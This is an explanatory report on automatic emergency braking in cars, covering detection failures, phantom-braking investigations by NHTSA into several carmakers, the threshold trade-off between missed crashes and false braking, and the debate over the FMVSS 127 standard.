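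### Clothing that helps drivers but not the checker

Reflective clothing makes pedestrians easier for drivers to see but can make them harder for AEB to detect. In tests reported in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a dummy in various outfits. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, the Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 didn't slow, whatever the street lighting. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one, and slowed by more than 80% in that one.

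More light didn't always help. With the dummy dressed in white, the CR-V didn't slow on an unlit road. It lost 95% of its speed when the crossing was lit to 10 lux, but only 62% at 20 lux, the level the federal government recommends. IIHS doesn't know why the Honda and Mazda systems had trouble with the strips, but suggests that the strips' movement confused the sensors.

AAA found similar differences between cars when it dressed its dummy in the high-visibility shirt and trousers that American road workers wear. At night, the Accord went from avoiding the dummy in two of five runs to never responding to it. The Malibu improved from one success to three, and the Camry avoided the dummy every time in either outfit. The clothing did not worsen the results in daylight.

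A checker is most useful when it works where the driver fails. If automatic braking misses a road worker in reflective clothing, an attentive driver will probably still see the worker. But on an unlit road, a pedestrian in dark clothes is hard for both the driver and the camera to see, so both are likely to miss the pedestrian.

### Motorcycles and trucks

Warning and automatic braking also prevent a smaller share of rear-end crashes when the vehicle ahead is a motorcycle or truck. Cicchino and Kidd (2024), in *Are front crash prevention systems less effective at preventing rear-end crashes*, compared more than 160,000 crashes in which a passenger vehicle rear-ended another vehicle. The two systems together reduced the crash rate by 53% when the struck vehicle was a passenger vehicle, 41% when it was a motorcycle and 38% when it was a medium or heavy truck.

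With the systems, 47 of every 100 crashes with passenger vehicles still happen, compared with 62 of every 100 with trucks, about a third more. Cicchino and Kidd estimate that if every passenger vehicle had the systems, and they worked as well for trucks and motorcycles as for cars, they could prevent over 5,500 more truck crashes and 500 more motorcycle crashes in the United States each year. According to IIHS, rear-end crashes with semitrailers kill more than 400 people a year, and rear impacts kill more than 200 motorcyclists.

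IIHS dropped its original test of vehicle-to-vehicle braking at the end of 2022 because every car it tested was earning the top rating. That test used only a car target, at 12 and 25 mph. The replacement, introduced in April 2024, runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. Of the first ten small SUVs tested, only one earned a good rating and two were rated acceptable (IIHS, 2024).

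Results have improved quickly since then. In February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles were rated good or acceptable. By March 2026, more than 70% of the 85 vehicles tested from model year 2025 had earned one of those ratings, as had more than 77% of the 2026 models tested so far (IIHS, 2026). The Mazda CX-5 went from poor in 2025 to good after a redesign for 2026, according to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards*.

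Cars with passing grades still hit some targets. In the February 2025 results, IIHS found that all the cars rated acceptable hit the motorcycle in the 43 mph tests, some at more than 25 mph. The run-by-run results from IIHS (2024) show that even the Forester, the one SUV rated good in the first group, slowed by only 32 mph in the 43 mph test with the motorcycle in the middle of the lane, and so hit it at about 11 mph. Cars rated poor hit the centred motorcycle even in the 31 mph tests.

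The IIHS semitrailer test covers only the warning, and the test driver steers away before impact. A good rating is therefore evidence that the car will alert its driver to a trailer, but not that it will brake for one.

### High speeds and the most serious crashes

Automatic braking in current cars still has trouble at the speeds where crashes are most dangerous. NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speed and in low light, though the agency gave no pass rates. In the track tests summarised in AAA's *Out with the Old (Automatic Emergency Braking), In with the New*, three of the four 2024 models avoided a collision at 45 mph, but none of those three did at 55 mph.

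PARTS found that AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 57.0% where the worst injury was minor to moderate, but by only 41.8% where someone died or was seriously injured. One likely reason is that a car travelling very fast can lose a lot of speed and still hit hard enough to kill.

PARTS cautions that fatal and serious crashes make up less than 1% of the rear-end crashes it studied, and that the small sample may have distorted the result. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, because the confidence interval for these crashes ends at 46.9%, below the 48.5% where the interval for all crashes begins. Bias is harder to rule out, since research cited by PARTS suggests that the assumptions behind quasi-induced exposure may not hold for fatal crashes. PARTS plans to study fatal crashes with a national database and a different measure of exposure.

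### How an average hides the gaps

The average reduction in crashes depends on where they happen as well as on how well the system works. Suppose pedestrian AEB prevents 32% of pedestrian crashes in daylight or under street lights and none on unlit roads at night. It would then prevent none for someone who drives only on unlit country roads at night. If 15% of all pedestrian crashes happen on unlit roads at night, the average reduction is 27%. If 35% of fatal pedestrian crashes happen there, the same system prevents only 21% of the fatal crashes, even if it works equally well at every speed.

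## False braking and the investigations into it

If AEB fails to detect a hazard, a driver who wasn't relying on it is no worse off than in a car without it. False braking, when AEB brakes although no crash is imminent, creates a new danger because the driver behind has no reason to expect it. Since 2019, NHTSA has investigated false braking in vehicles from Nissan, Honda, Volkswagen and Daimler. Owners have sent thousands of reports to the agency and the carmakers, but these don't measure how often false braking happens.

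### Three problems that drivers call phantom braking

Drivers use the name "phantom braking" for almost any slowing they can't explain, which covers three different problems:

- AEB brakes for nothing, for example because it takes a shadow or a bridge for an obstacle in the car's path.
- AEB brakes for a real object that the driver was already dealing with.
- The cruise control or driving system slows the car without cause, and AEB plays no part.

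AEB can brake unnecessarily for a real object, such as a car turning off the road. Suppose a driver doing 50 km/h is 12 metres behind a car that has slowed to 15 km/h to turn. The gap is closing at 35 km/h, so a collision is 1.2 seconds away, and avoiding it would take 3.9 m/s² of braking. The driver can see that the other car will be out of the lane in 0.8 seconds and carries on. If the AEB software wrongly predicts that the other car will stay in the lane, it may brake even though its sensors have measured everything correctly.

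To prevent false braking for shadows and bridges on an empty road, engineers have to improve how the system recognises obstacles. Preventing false braking for the turning car requires better predictions or a longer wait before the system brakes. Neither repair helps when the cruise control is at fault, because the error is then in the primary controller rather than the checker.

A driver's complaint often isn't enough to separate these cases. A driver who saw nothing ahead may have overlooked a real hazard, and may not know which system applied the brakes. The car's records are more useful. In *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024), NHTSA asked Honda for the speed at the start and end of each braking event, how long and how hard the car braked, and whether AEB or another system had started the braking, with any other system to be named. NHTSA also asked about overpasses, construction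 plates, debris and traffic cones at each location.

### How much room the driver behind needs

The danger to following traffic depends mainly on how much speed the car loses. Suppose the car in front slows by Δ*v*, and the driver behind brakes in exactly the same way *t* seconds later. By the time both cars are travelling at the same speed again, the gap has shrunk by:

lost gap = Δ*v* × *t*

If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, a 5 mph slowdown shortens the gap between the cars by 3.4 metres and a 20 mph slowdown shortens it by 13 metres. Braking from 100 km/h to a standstill shortens it by 42 metres. A driver following one second behind at 100 km/h has a gap of 28 metres, and so would avoid a collision in the first two cases but hit the car in the third. A false alarm that lasts a second is therefore much less dangerous than one that stops the car. Crashes of this kind can't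 be very common in recent cars, since the PARTS mileage study found no rise in how often other vehicles hit cars with AEB from behind.

### Honda's two open investigations

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of the Honda Insight and Honda Passport in March 2024. Claims Journal reported that the evaluation covered 250,712 vehicles from model years 2019 to 2022 and began with 46 complaints. A preliminary evaluation is the first stage of a defect investigation. The second is an engineering analysis, which NHTSA must carry out before it can demand a recall.

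The agency moved to the second stage on 17 January 2025 and added the 2023 Passport, which brought the total to 295,125 vehicles. By then it had received 106 complaints, and Honda knew of 412 reports, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). Without duplicates, the reports concerned 475 vehicles, and three of the reports alleged a crash. The document's summary table lists three injury incidents with eight people hurt, but its text mentions two reports of injury. These are owners' allegations, and NHTSA had not said that AEB caused any of the crashes.

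Early news coverage also mentioned fires, but NHTSA described all three incidents as alleged crashes. The mention of fires probably came from the agency's form, which counts crashes and fires on the same line.

Honda told the agency that some customers possibly had "an inadequate understanding" of the system and its limitations. But many owners said dealers couldn't reproduce the braking, or had told them it was normal. Honda's explanation could account for complaints about braking for a real object, such as the turning car in the example. It is less convincing when a car brakes on an empty road, because a better-informed driver would be just as surprised. A dealer's failure to reproduce the fault is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, since a fault that depends on a particular place or angle of light won't show up in a workshop.

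NHTSA's other Honda investigation is about ten times as large. It began in February 2022 with about 1.7 million CR-V SUVs and Accord saloons, and in April 2024 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis of about 3 million vehicles. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported 2,876 consumer complaints. NHTSA said it had received 1,294 itself, so the higher figure probably includes Honda's own reports. Of the complaints NHTSA received, 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Reports from all sources alleged 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents.

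NHTSA has not published a cause for either group of Hondas, but the questions in its July 2024 letter indicate what it was considering. It asked how far out of alignment a sensor could be before the car detected the problem, and whether radars on other cars could interfere. It also asked whether a driver whose foot is already on the accelerator has to lift it completely and press again to override the braking. If so, overriding would take longer than many drivers expect.

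Neither investigation appears to have been closed or to have led to a recall by early December 2026. CarBuzz's *Honda's Phantom Braking Legal Battle Is Finally Over After Nearly A Decade*, written after a spring 2026 trial over the same problem, describes the CR-V and Accord investigation as ongoing.

That trial concerned CR-Vs from 2017 to 2019 and Accords from 2018 to 2020. Honda argued that its system was imperfect but not defective, and that the owner's manuals explained its limits. The jury rejected the owners' contract claims but could not agree on a claim under California consumer-protection law, according to Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026). Honda's win was therefore partial, although Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda* reported it simply as a win. The contract verdict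 doesn't establish whether the cars brake without cause, or how often.

### Nissan's railway crossings and bridges

Nissan's case has a much clearer cause. Latta (2020) said in *Response to PE19-010*, Nissan's formal answer to NHTSA, that AEB in 2017 and 2018 Rogue SUVs could mistake certain railway crossings and low overhead structures for obstacles in the car's path. Every incident the company investigated depended on the location.

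Bridges are difficult for a car's radar partly because, from a distance, they are only a small angle above it. If a bridge's underside is 5 metres above the road and the radar is half a metre up, the bridge is 4.5 metres higher than the radar, which is an angle of only 2.6 degrees from 100 metres away. A radar that measures vertical angles poorly could place the bridge at bumper height, and metal gives a strong echo.

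Nissan released new software in mid-2018, but at first offered it mainly to owners who had noticed the problem and whose cars were still under warranty. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned NHTSA in March 2019 to investigate, arguing that this was not an adequate long-term solution. The agency agreed that September. According to NHTSA's *False Automatic Emergency Braking* (2019), the investigation covered 553,860 vehicles and began with 843 complaints, including 14 alleged crashes and five alleged injuries involving whiplash and bruising.

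Two weeks before the investigation opened, Nissan extended the offer to all owners. Nissan's *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Voluntary Service Campaign* (2019) told dealers to reprogram the radar and the driver-assistance software in roughly 583,000 Rogues and related models, which would take about an hour per vehicle. It also stated that the campaign was not a safety recall. By June 2020, dealers had updated 56% of the vehicles. Latta reported that complaints about updated vehicles were significantly less frequent than before the update, though the public part of the answer gives no figures.

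Nissan maintained that the false braking dissatisfied customers but did not pose an unreasonable safety risk, partly because the system limits braking force above 25 mph (40 km/h), releases the brakes once it no longer detects a target, and lets the driver override it with the accelerator or the steering. By the formula above, losing less speed protects the driver behind. But weaker braking at high speed also means a harder impact when the obstacle is real.

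Nissan also questioned whether AEB had caused the reported crashes. By March 2020 it knew of 30 alleged collisions, all minor, involving 2017 to 2020 Rogues and some Sentra saloons included for comparison. It was able to inspect 11 of the vehicles. It found that AEB might have been involved in four of those collisions, and found no evidence of this in the other seven. Some crashes in the complaint counts therefore probably had other causes, but the share is uncertain because Nissan had an interest in the result and did not inspect the vehicles in the other 19 collisions.

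*NHTSA Defect Investigations for the 2019 Nissan Rogue*, a listing on a consumer-complaints website, still showed the case as pending in early 2026, more than six years after NHTSA opened it.

### The same trucks with different checkers

False braking is more worrying in a heavy truck because a following car can run underneath it. In May 2023, NHTSA began investigating about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks made by Daimler Trucks North America (DTNA) from model years 2017 to 2022, according to CBS News' *US opens probe into Freightliner trucks automatically braking without obstacle in road* (2023). The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 23 October 2025, the date on its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025).

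DTNA had received 315 reports and NHTSA had received 32. The company said the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by 5 mph. If so, by the calculation above, a driver following the truck would usually lose less than 4 metres of the gap.

Daimler sold these trucks with different AEB systems. NHTSA found similar failure rates in three versions of Daimler's own system, Detroit Assurance. Trucks of the same models and years with OnGuard, a system from the supplier Wabco, had a significantly lower rate of claims. The difference more likely comes from the sensors and software than from drivers' misunderstanding, since there is no obvious reason why drivers would understand one system better than the other. OnGuard may not be the better checker, however, because a system that brakes less readily will produce fewer false alarms but may also miss more real obstacles.

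In a letter to truck owners, DTNA warned that an overpass above Moser Farm Road, near Louisville, Kentucky, could trigger false emergency braking in trucks that drove over it. The feature responsible was only on the southbound side. DTNA asked the state's transport department to deal with the problem and advised drivers to avoid the overpass until it did. It also believed that systems other than Detroit Assurance would probably react to the same spot.

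A warning about a single bridge doesn't fix the automatic emergency braking system. The wider investigation was still open on 27 April 2026, when NHTSA asked DTNA for information in *Information Request ID EA25006-01*.

### A recall for false braking

In February 2024, General Motors recalled 55,755 model-year 2023 Chevrolet Colorado and GMC Canyon pickups because the front camera module could detect an obstacle that wasn't there and trigger AEB. The recall record, *Emergency braking can activate unexpectedly* (2024), gives a completion rate of about 93%.

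General Motors treated unexpected braking as a safety defect that increased the risk of a crash, while Nissan treated a similar fault as a matter of customer satisfaction. The repair has reached 93% of the General Motors owners, compared with 56% for Nissan, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Nissan's dates from only ten months after the company invited all owners to come in.

### Tesla's cars slowed under cruise control

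The best-known case, Tesla's, involves adaptive cruise control rather than AEB. Cars slowed unexpectedly while cruise control was on, either by itself or as part of the Autopilot or Full Self-Driving systems. Complaints began to rise in November 2021, and in February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation of 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case on 29 June 2026, explains how the agency distinguished the unexpected slowing from AEB. The slowing never happened with the cruise and driving systems off, but AEB is active in these cars whether those systems are on or off. AEB also gives a visible and audible warning when it intervenes.

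In a typical event, a car traveling at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, with nothing ahead in its lane. Slowing by 15 mph over two seconds is a deceleration of 3.4 m/s², about as strong as the partial braking stage of some AEB systems. Many drivers reported sunny conditions with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the slowing by pressing the accelerator, and the cars neither stopped nor left their lanes.

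NHTSA identified no collisions. It concluded that the braking had not shortened the gap to the vehicles behind enough to cause one, which is plausible. At 70 mph, a driver one second behind has a gap of 31 metres, and a 20 mph slowdown shortens that gap by 13 metres. A driver who was following more closely or looking away could still have hit the Tesla.

The problem may have come partly from Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data matched this change, but did not say the change caused it. The reports of braking for shadows fit this explanation, since a shadow gives no radar echo but can look like an object in a camera image. Nissan's system had the reverse problem with metal bridges, which do return radar echoes, so removing one sensor may only replace one kind of false detection with another.

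Tesla issued two software updates, in February and March 2022, that addressed the unexpected slowing. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have helped, but the fall doesn't prove it. NHTSA noted that complaints had risen around the time of a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and related media coverage. As that publicity faded, fewer owners would have complained even if the cars had behaved the same.

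The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low. It stated that the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists, and that it could act again. The case ended there, without any action by Tesla. NHTSA can also close a preliminary evaluation to take a case further. On 18 December 2024, it closed its preliminary evaluation of false braking in 156,376 Volkswagen Atlas SUVs, covered in NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024). NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024) records that the agency opened an engineering analysis under the same title that day, apparently to continue the work.

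In Simplex terms, the fault in the Teslas was in the primary controller, and the person at the wheel corrected it. AEB could not have done so, because a checker that can only brake cannot undo braking that the primary controller has wrongly started. The Tesla complaints therefore don't show how often a checker brakes falsely, although they do show that a computer in charge of the speed can brake falsely too. NHTSA has also investigated hard braking by driverless cars.

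### Why complaints don't give a rate

An engineer judging a checker would want to know how often it brakes falsely per million miles. Complaint counts can't provide this rate because they don't show the total number of false braking events or the miles driven.

Most owners who experience false braking never report it to the regulator. The Center for Auto Safety cited 87 complaints about the Nissan Rogue in its 2019 petition. When NHTSA opened its investigation six months later, the Center learned there were almost ten times as many. In each of the four cases below, the manufacturer knew of several times more reports than NHTSA had received.

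| Investigation | Vehicles | Reports to NHTSA | Reports to the manufacturer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 1,182 | 25,731 | 22 |
| Daimler trucks | about 250,000 | 32 | 315 | 10 |
| Nissan Rogue | 553,860 | 129 | 750 | 6 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 106 | 412 | 4 |

The ratio ranges from 4 to 22, so no standard factor can be used to scale up NHTSA's count. The manufacturers' figures are also incomplete, because many drivers who experience a false alarm don't report it.

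How a company searches its files also affects the total. To find relevant complaints for NHTSA, Latta and colleagues looked for records that contained both a phrase such as "automatic emergency brake" or "AEB" and a term such as "random" or "on its own". A complaint that the car "slammed on the brakes on its own" would not have matched, because it doesn't name the system.

The counts can also understate or overstate false braking in other ways. A count of vehicles includes a car once even if it brakes falsely every week. The Tesla document lists 25,731 reports at the company and 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers. If those are the cars behind the reports, each car averages about seven reports. Publicity can raise the number of complaints when nothing about the cars has changed. NHTSA had 99 complaints about Tesla at the end of 2021 and 314 less than seven weeks later. Some reports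 may not involve AEB, such as those about seven of the 11 vehicles that Nissan inspected after alleged collisions.

The complaint counts for the Insight and Passport are consistent with very different rates of false braking, depending on what share of events owners reported. For a rough calculation, suppose each of the 295,125 vehicles had covered 12,000 miles a year for three years, or 10.6 billion miles in total. The 475 reports would then come to one for every 22 million miles. If owners reported one false braking event in ten, the true rate would be one per 2.2 million miles, and most drivers would never experience one. If they reported one in a thousand, it would be one per 22,000 miles, or about one every two years for each driver.

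Naturalistic driving studies avoid the reporting problem. Researchers fit cameras and recorders to ordinary people's cars, log every mile, and review the video each time AEB brakes. They can then divide the false activations by the miles driven, and separate braking for nothing from braking for a real object. But false braking may be too rare for a study of moderate size to measure well. A hundred cars driven 12,000 miles each would cover 1.2 million miles in a year. At one false activation per 100,000 miles, the researchers would expect 12. If they found 12, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6 to 21. At one per million miles, there is a 30% chance that they would see none. If they saw none, they could conclude only that the rate was probably below one per 400,000 miles.

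Carmakers are in a better position to measure false braking, because many new cars store braking events and some transmit them. Data from 295,125 vehicles would cover 1.2 million miles in about three hours. Someone would still have to decide which activations were false, so the cars would need to save images or sensor readings along with each braking event.

In a July 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Honda for any requirements for the false positive rate, and for the curve that shows how false alarms trade off against real detections as the designer changes the threshold. Honda supplied its incident data in files marked confidential, and the public version of its reply does not include a false-braking rate.

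## Setting the threshold between missed crashes and false braking

AEB software estimates how likely a crash is and brakes when the estimate passes a threshold. If engineers lower the threshold, the car brakes earlier and prevents more crashes, but it also brakes more often when there would have been no crash. Only better sensing or prediction can reduce both errors at once.

In the earlier example, a car travelling at 80 km/h doesn't brake until the last moment when the driver could still steer clear, 0.76 seconds before impact, and it hits a stationary vehicle at about 50 km/h. If it starts braking 1 second before impact, it hits at 35 km/h. At 1.23 seconds it just stops in time, but it also interrupts drivers who were about to swerve.

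Better sensing can let a car catch more emergencies while braking falsely less often. As an invented example, suppose the software gives every close approach a danger score. Scores average 0 for harmless approaches and 3 for real emergencies, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 2, the car brakes in 84% of emergencies and 2.3% of harmless approaches. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 raises the share of emergencies caught to 93% but almost triples the rate of false braking, to 6.7%. If a better sensor instead raises the average emergency score to 4, a threshold of 2.5 catches the same 93% of emergencies, with false braking in only 0.6% of harmless approaches.

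### A rule for when to brake

The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Let *p* be the probability of a crash if the system doesn't brake, *H* the harm that braking would avoid and *F* the harm done by false braking. The system should brake when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *H*)

If braking would avoid 50 times as much harm as braking by mistake would cause, the car should brake as soon as a crash is more than about 2% likely. If it would avoid only four times as much harm, as might happen in slow traffic with a lorry close behind, the threshold is 20%. A mistaken warning does much less harm than full braking by mistake, which is a good reason to warn the driver at a lower probability.

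This rule compares braking now with not braking at all, but the software can also wait a tenth of a second and check again. While the car still has room to stop, waiting adds almost no risk and gives the sensors time to gather more evidence. But at 80 km/h, a car that starts full braking a tenth of a second after the last moment to brake hits the stationary vehicle at 23 km/h. With accurate sensors, the best time to decide is therefore close to that last moment, which is also where Simplex places its boundary.

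At high speed, a crash may still be unlikely at that moment because the driver can steer. Suppose only one in 20 drivers who get that close at 80 km/h would crash. If a crash does 50 times as much harm as false braking, then under the rule the system should brake for all 20, although 19 of them didn't need it. The value of *F* should also include the protection lost when annoyed drivers switch the system off. That loss is hard to measure, but it is the one the F-16 pilot had in mind when warning about a single false fly-up.

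### Why most interventions can be false

Emergencies are so rare that even an accurate system can brake falsely more often than correctly. Suppose that a true emergency and a false trigger each occur once every 100,000 miles, and that the system catches 90% of emergencies. Over 10 million miles, it would brake correctly 90 times and falsely 100 times, so about 53% of its interventions would be false.

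The table changes one of these invented figures at a time.

| Case, over 10 million miles | Correct braking | False braking | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| The system catches every emergency | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| A tenth as many false triggers | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| A tenth as many emergencies | 9 | 100 | 92% |

Cutting false triggers greatly reduces the share of interventions that are false, whereas catching every emergency barely affects it. The last row could describe a very careful driver, for whom the same system would almost always be wrong when it braked. The share therefore depends on the driver as well as on the checker.

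One false trigger in 100,000 miles is already a demanding target. At an average of 30 mph, a car takes about 3,300 hours to cover that distance. If the software decides ten times a second whether to brake, it makes 120 million decisions in that time and can brake wrongly only once.

A system may still be worth having even if 53% of its interventions are false. Under the decision rule, its 90 correct interventions outweigh its 100 false ones if the average correct intervention does at least 1.11 times as much good as the average false one does harm. But someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would experience false braking about once every eight years and a correct intervention slightly less often, and might reasonably conclude that the system doesn't work.

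### How engineers reduce false braking

A second type of sensor helps if it makes different mistakes. A radar may mistake a bridge for an obstacle, and a camera may mistake a shadow for one, but rarely in the same place. Suppose that each sensor detects 95% of real obstacles and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, it detects about 90% of real obstacles and almost never brakes for a shadow or a bridge. If it brakes when either sensor reports one, it detects 99.75% but also brakes for the false alarms of both. Engineers still have to choose how much agreement to require, and no extra sensor will help when the obstacle is real but the prediction is wrong, as with the car that was about to turn off the road.

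The software can also wait to brake until several images in a row show an obstacle, as the program that Pan and colleagues tested does. If random noise creates a false obstacle in one image in a thousand, the chance that it does so in three given images in a row is one in a billion. At 20 images a second, waiting for two more images takes a tenth of a second. The delay does no harm if the sensors detect the obstacle early enough, but it can cause a collision when a pedestrian steps out at the last moment. Waiting also does little to prevent false braking for shadows, which look the same from one image to the next.

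Engineers can also limit how much speed the system can remove. If the limit is 20 km/h and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, false braking shortens the gap by about 8 metres. Without a limit, braking from 80 km/h to a standstill shortens it by 33 metres. But in a real emergency at 80 km/h, the limit would mean the car still hits the obstacle at 60 km/h. Applying the limit only when the software's confidence is low reduces this problem.

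Carmakers also treat unintended braking as a hazard. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronic systems, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. A higher rating requires stricter development and testing. Unintended full braking on a motorway is a serious hazard because the driver behind may be unable to avoid a crash. Engineers can reduce the hazard by adding a small, separately verified routine that acts as a checker on AEB, limiting how hard or how long it may brake.

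ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software bug. A camera system that mistakes a shadow for a car may be working as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction.

### What the American standard requires

Carmakers choose the threshold, but a regulator's tests can push them to make their cars brake earlier or later. NHTSA's standard, FMVSS 127, mostly pushes them toward earlier or harder braking. When it issued the standard in May 2024, NHTSA argued that the carmakers' voluntary commitment covered speeds only up to 25 mph (40 km/h), while the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur at higher speeds. It estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 non-fatal injuries a year.

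*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) requires that the car not touch the target vehicle in any of the tests with a vehicle ahead.

| Vehicle ahead | Test speed, AEB alone | Test speed, driver also brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 10 to 80 km/h | 70 to 100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 km/h | 70 to 100 km/h |
| Braking at 0.3 to 0.5 g from the car's own speed | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

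When the driver also brakes, they press the pedal about one second after the warning. Separate tests use pedestrian dummies, in daylight and in near-total darkness. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle from 80 km/h, the system has to start braking almost half a second before the last moment when the driver could steer around it.

The test with a braking vehicle shows how little time the system may have to judge what the other driver is doing. In the hardest version, both cars are travelling at 80 km/h, 12 metres apart, when the one in front brakes at 0.5 g. If the car behind can brake at 9 m/s², it must be braking fully within about 1.5 seconds to avoid a collision. But if the driver in front releases the brake after one second, the car behind then needs to slow at only 1.3 m/s², and full braking would be excessive. The system therefore has about half a second to tell a brief slowdown from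 a hard stop, and its brakes need part of that time to build up force.

The standard also includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover holes during roadworks, 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, from the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems, describes the other as a pass-through test with two vehicles positioned outside the car's path. The car fails if AEB adds 0.25 g or more to the deceleration the driver's own braking would produce, so it can pass even if it brakes slightly for the plate. Braking just below the limit for one second would slow the car by almost 9 km/h. If the driver behind took 1.5 seconds to react, the gap would shrink by less than 4 metres.

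These tests leave out some of the best-known causes of false braking. The general test conditions in the eCFR don't allow the car to pass beneath a bridge or overhead sign, so the tests can't reveal the faults that Nissan and Daimler found under or near bridges. They also exclude driving towards or away from a low sun. A system could pass both tests and still brake falsely every few thousand miles on real roads.

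UN rules test for false reactions somewhat differently. Regulation 131, for lorries and buses, has used a similar pass-through test, in which the vehicle drives at 50 km/h between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. It must neither warn nor start emergency braking, which is stricter than the American limit of 0.25 g. Regulation 152, for cars and vans, asks the manufacturer to show the approval authority that the system avoids braking when no collision is imminent. The situations to consider include a car ahead that turns off the road and a bend with a stationary object just beyond the guard rail. In these situations the object is real and the system has to predict that the vehicle won't hit it, which a steel plate doesn't test. Neither approach measures how often false braking happens in ordinary driving.

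### The carmakers' objections

In June 2024, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US carmakers' association, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. Toyota and Volkswagen filed petitions too. They argued that a car can avoid all contact at these speeds only by braking earlier, when a crash is less certain.

Toyota said engineers can design a system to allow for bends and parked cars, but not to predict what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar argument about pedestrians, who may change course and avoid the collision themselves. The Alliance submitted a simulation of a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction. To avoid contact, the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds. A human driver behind it could not react that fast, so the Alliance concluded that the driver would probably hit the car.

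NHTSA rejected these arguments in November 2024 as largely speculative. It pointed out that the simulation showed what false braking might cause, but didn't show that the rule would make false braking more common. The carmakers had provided no data on the size of any increase, and the agency knew of no source for such data. Its cost-benefit analysis therefore assumed that cars built to the new standard would brake falsely as often as current ones.

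That assumption is the weakest part of NHTSA's case. The agency counted the injuries that more effective AEB would prevent, but no additional false braking. The assumption could still be right, because cars can pass the tests without braking earlier. The 2024 Jeep in AAA's tests stopped in time mainly by braking harder than the 2017 model, and better sensors can also help. But harder braking is less likely to be enough in faster tests, because tyre grip limits how hard a car can brake.

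NHTSA also argued that the rule's benefits are 17 to 21 times its costs, so extra rear-end crashes are unlikely to outweigh the benefits. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year. If the rule led to one extra false braking event per 100,000 miles, there would be about 30 million a year once every vehicle complied. If about one in 1,200 of these events injured someone, they would cancel the expected reduction in non-fatal injuries. The true share is probably much lower, since most false braking is brief and often nobody is close behind. However, neither the carmakers nor NHTSA estimated how much false braking would increase or how often it injures someone.

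### Low-speed contact and repeated tests

Toyota and Volkswagen suggested allowing the car to hit the target at up to 10 km/h. This would let systems wait only slightly longer before braking. A car braking at 9 m/s² slows from 10 km/h to a stop in 43 centimetres, so from 80 km/h it could start braking just 0.02 seconds later and stay within the limit. The software would gain little information about what a pedestrian intends to do in that time.

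The allowance would mainly help cars that narrowly fail a test. In NHTSA's 2023 research, the best car made contact in only three of the five runs with a braking vehicle ahead, and in no other test. It hit the target at about 5 km/h or less, so with the allowance it would have passed every test.

NHTSA refused to allow slow impacts in its tests because even these injure people. It calculated that allowing them in the pedestrian tests would lead to an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death each year. In monetary terms, this harm equals about 5% of the benefit it expected from the pedestrian requirements.

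Carmakers also wanted cars to be allowed to fail some runs, and one suggestion was to require success in five runs out of seven. A car that avoids the target 95% of the time has a 99.6% chance of passing such a test, but only a 70% chance of succeeding in all seven runs. If a single failed run means failing the test, the carmaker has to build in a larger margin. The Alliance said that changes in temperature and road surface can alter stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 metres or more. At 100 km/h, braking 3 metres earlier means braking about 0.1 seconds earlier. A strict pass mark could therefore lead carmakers to lower the threshold even if the test speeds stayed the same.

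NHTSA replied that its older brake standard allows several attempts because human test drivers don't always brake perfectly, while the AEB tests use either the car's own system or a braking robot. That explains the older standard's allowance, but it doesn't show that AEB performs the same way each time. The agency also argued that cars designed to meet the AEB standard would vary less than the ones it had tested.

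### Whether recalls can deal with false braking

NHTSA says it can deal with false braking through defect investigations and recalls. The Alliance called this unfair to carmakers if the standard itself forces them to make AEB more sensitive. It compared the problem to early airbags, which inflated so forcefully that they injured some people. NHTSA solved that problem by changing the airbag standard, and the Alliance wanted it to change the AEB standard too.

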